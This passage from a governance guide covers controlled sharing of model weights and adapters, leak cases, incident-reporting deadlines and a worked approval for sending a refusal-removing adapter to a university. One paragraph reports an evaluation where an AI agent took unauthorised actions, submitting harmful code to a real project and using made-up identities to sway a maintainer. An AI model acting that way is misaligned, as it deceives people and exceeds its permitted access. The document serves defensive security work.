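- **Deletion.** The recipient deletes every copy by a set date, including backups and merged versions, and signs a statement to that effect.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. These are useful when the recipient's job is to criticise the sender.

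Signed terms with one university are easier to enforce than a public licence, because the sender knows who agreed to them. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence expressly banned this. Even with signed terms, the sender can't verify that the recipient has deleted the weights. It helps if the recipient's software has to fetch the decryption key from the sender each time it loads the model. The sender can then destroy the key on the end date, though a decrypted copy that someone saved would still work.

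The digital signature shows who sent the file, which a hash can't do. An attacker who replaces the file in transit can also replace a hash that travels with it. The recipient can detect the swap by checking the signature, as long as it got the sender's public key beforehand from a source it trusts. The decryption key is sent last so that a file that goes to the wrong address can't be read. The key should go by a different route, such as a call to a number from the university's directory, because an intruder in the recipient's mailbox could otherwise get both the file and the key.

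On the review date, the sender checks who still works on the project, whether the machine has changed and whether the need remains. If nobody replies, the permission should end.

### OpenAI at Los Alamos and Gemini in customers' data centres

Developers of closed models sometimes place weights on other organizations' premises. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to run one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. This was a conditional copy for a recipient with guards, cleared staff and decades of experience keeping nuclear secrets. A developer who cites it as a precedent for placing weights in a university's server room should first compare the security of the two sites.

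Google sells such installations. In August 2025 it made Gemini generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run in their own data centres, even without an internet connection. The hardware supports confidential computing, so the customer can hold the disks without being able to read the weights. If the machine is disconnected, Google can't observe misuse or switch the model off remotely, so it has to rely more on the hardware and the contract.

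### Leaks after limited sharing

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights kept circulating, so vetting applicants no longer limited who could get them.

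In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The watermark could help identify the copy, but it did not deter the person who uploaded it.

Failures from 2025 and 2026 have taken other forms. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could read without stealing a model. It held over a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

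The other case happened at AISI, a recipient that most developers would consider safe. AISI tested Anthropic's models with internet access on and the provider's cyber safeguards off. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used made-up identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. A trustworthy recipient can still do damage with an altered model, so the security check has to cover which systems the model can reach, in addition to who has access to it.

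### What a holder can do after a leak

The holder should first confirm that the leaked file is the registered one by checking its hash or comparing weight changes. It can then revoke keys and accounts to prevent further copying, ask hosting sites to remove the file, and question the people whose copies match any watermark in it. If logs leaked, the holder should cancel every password and access key in them and warn the affected customers and individuals. If the artefact has a dangerous skill, other developers and the likely targets need to know early, because defence may be the only remaining way to limit harm. Anyone assessing uplift should also include the leaked model in the public baseline from the day of the leak.

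Planning makes incident response faster. OpenAI divides its response to critical safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation and mitigation, then external reporting. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoy model weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder opened them.

The largest developers also have legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The EU Code sets several deadlines for an initial report to the European Commission's AI Office, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

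| Event | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, with nobody hurt | No duty on that ground alone | 5 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it meets the act's definition | 2 days |
| A death | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days, if it meets the definition | 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |

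SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its best model stolen and not have to report it under that law. The Code treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach. It also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

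Neither regime would cover most adapters. Training Llama 3.3 70B took roughly 6 × 70.6 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6% of the Californian threshold. A leak of prompt logs is more likely to trigger a duty to report, because the logs may contain personal data and the GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach.

### A university's request from start to finish

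Suppose a laboratory in California claims in a published paper that a certain pattern in an adapter's matrices reveals whether the adapter removes refusals. A university in another state wants to check the claim. It asks for the adapter from the paper, a 414 MB file that removes refusals from Llama 3.3 70B, and for 5,000 transcripts of the laboratory's tests. One of the four people who will work on the project is an Indian citizen on a student visa.

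| Check | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Both items are Restricted; the adapter's owner wrote the paper | The owner may sponsor the request but not approve it |
| Mark | Non-transferable, exceptions possible | The heads of safety and security must decide |
| Need | Prompting the model would not reveal the matrices | Hosted access is not enough |
| Uplift | Score of 0.79, against 0.80 for the best public stripped version | Passes |
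| Licence | Meta's terms; permissive terms on the training data | Send the agreement and notice, under a name that begins with "Llama" |
| Export | Unpublished file, no control-list entry found, no sanctions match | No licence needed; screen again on the day of delivery |
| Security | The server reached an outside software site in the first demonstration | Passes after the university closes the connection |

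The scores are invented and use the measure from the uplift assessment. The adapted model gets 82% of the questions right and complies with 96% of harmful requests. The public version also gets 82% right and complies with 98%. With 1,600 questions for each rate, the margin is −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.01. The whole interval is below the limit of 0.05 that the laboratory had set beforehand. Comparing two versions of the same base is also a strict test, because anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can now start with a much stronger open-weight model.

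The adapter is unpublished, so the exemption for public material doesn't cover it, and giving it to the Indian student is a deemed export. If no control-list entry or government letter applies, that release probably needs no licence. If a recipient were a citizen of an embargoed country, the laboratory would need legal advice before anyone sent anything. The laboratory asks all four people the same questions so that it doesn't single out anyone with a foreign-sounding name. The agreement forbids copies on laptops, partly because travelling home to another country with one would be an ordinary export.

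The transcripts need their own decision. Half came from the adapted model and half from the original.

| Transcripts | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From the adapted model | 2,500 | Withheld; scores sent instead |
| From the original, with a hazardous question or answer | 310 | Withheld |
| From the original, with a real customer's details | 15 | Withheld |
| The rest from the original | 2,175 | Sent |

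The university could regenerate many of the withheld answers because it will have the adapter and 2,175 of the prompts. For this reason, the laboratory has to judge the two items together and keeps back the hazardous questions as well as the answers. Withholding the adapted model's text still has some value, because anyone can read or forward a text file, while running a 70-billion-parameter model takes equipment and effort.

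The two approvers disagree at first. The head of safety prefers on-site work, which would leave no copy outside. The university replies that a check carried out on the laboratory's own machines would be less independent, and that it expects to rerun its analysis for months. Because a public version works at least as well, one more copy adds little danger. They settle on a conditional copy for six months. The record reads:

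| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Conditional copy of the adapter; 2,175 transcripts; scores for all 5,000 |
| Approvers | Heads of safety and security, each with a separate written view |
| Objection | Head of safety first preferred on-site work |
| Evidence | Uplift test, with the date and name of the public model |
| Conditions | Four named people, one server, no onward sharing, no merging |
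| Delivery | Hashes, signature check, key given by phone, signed receipt |
| Review | Six months after delivery; the permission ends without a renewal |
| What would change the decision | A failed security check, a new control-list entry, or a request to add a dangerous skill |

Kembery and Reed recommend the last field, which avoids disputes later. In the fourth month, the student graduates and a colleague asks to take over. The sponsor screens the colleague, both sides sign an amendment, and the security team removes the student's access. At six months, the university signs a deletion statement and the laboratory destroys the key.

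### If the base model were closed

Suppose the adapter strips the refusals from the laboratory's own unreleased model. The adapter does almost nothing without that model, so a request for a working copy is also a request for the full weights. Together they make a helpful-only model with no public equivalent. The mark would read "non-transferable, no exceptions", and neither department head could approve the transfer. In the earlier example of such a model, the uplift margin was 0.21, far above any limit the laboratory would accept.

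The bar should hold even if the university answers that it only needs to examine the adapter's matrices and has no use for the base. That argument has some merit, since the adapter would be harmless alone. But the laboratory couldn't recall the adapter, and if the base leaked a year later, everyone with a copy could produce a helpful-only version within minutes.

The laboratory could offer on-site work instead. The university would bring its analysis program, the laboratory would run it beside the adapter, and the results would leave the site after a check for secrets. To keep the work independent, the university should choose the tests and have the right to state publicly what it could not examine. All 5,000 transcripts would start at Critical, and even the harmless ones could help train a copy of the model, so the laboratory might release only scores and a small sample. The student's citizenship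 would also matter more, because a government letter could require a licence before the student opened the weights on site.

### Signs that a procedure exists only on paper

- The record shows no refusals, and no request that came back for changes.
- Some approvals have later dates than the deliveries they cover.
- The same two people approve everything within minutes.
- Review dates have passed, but the recipients still have access.
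- Nobody can find a receipt or a deletion statement.
- The network logs show recipients that the register lacks.
- Nobody has ever reported a breach of the rules.

The last sign, a spotless record, is easy to mistake for success, but a record with small failures is more believable. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company's current policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedure, not whether its decisions were good.

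Publishing a framework is weak evidence that anyone uses it. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework. Meta had not promised to publish one, so outsiders could not tell whether it had done the assessment privately.

An auditor can test a procedure in an afternoon by picking 30 outgoing files at random and asking for the request, the approval and the receipt for each. If a tenth of all transfers skipped approval, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The sample has to come from the network logs, because the approvals folder will not include transfers that nobody approved.
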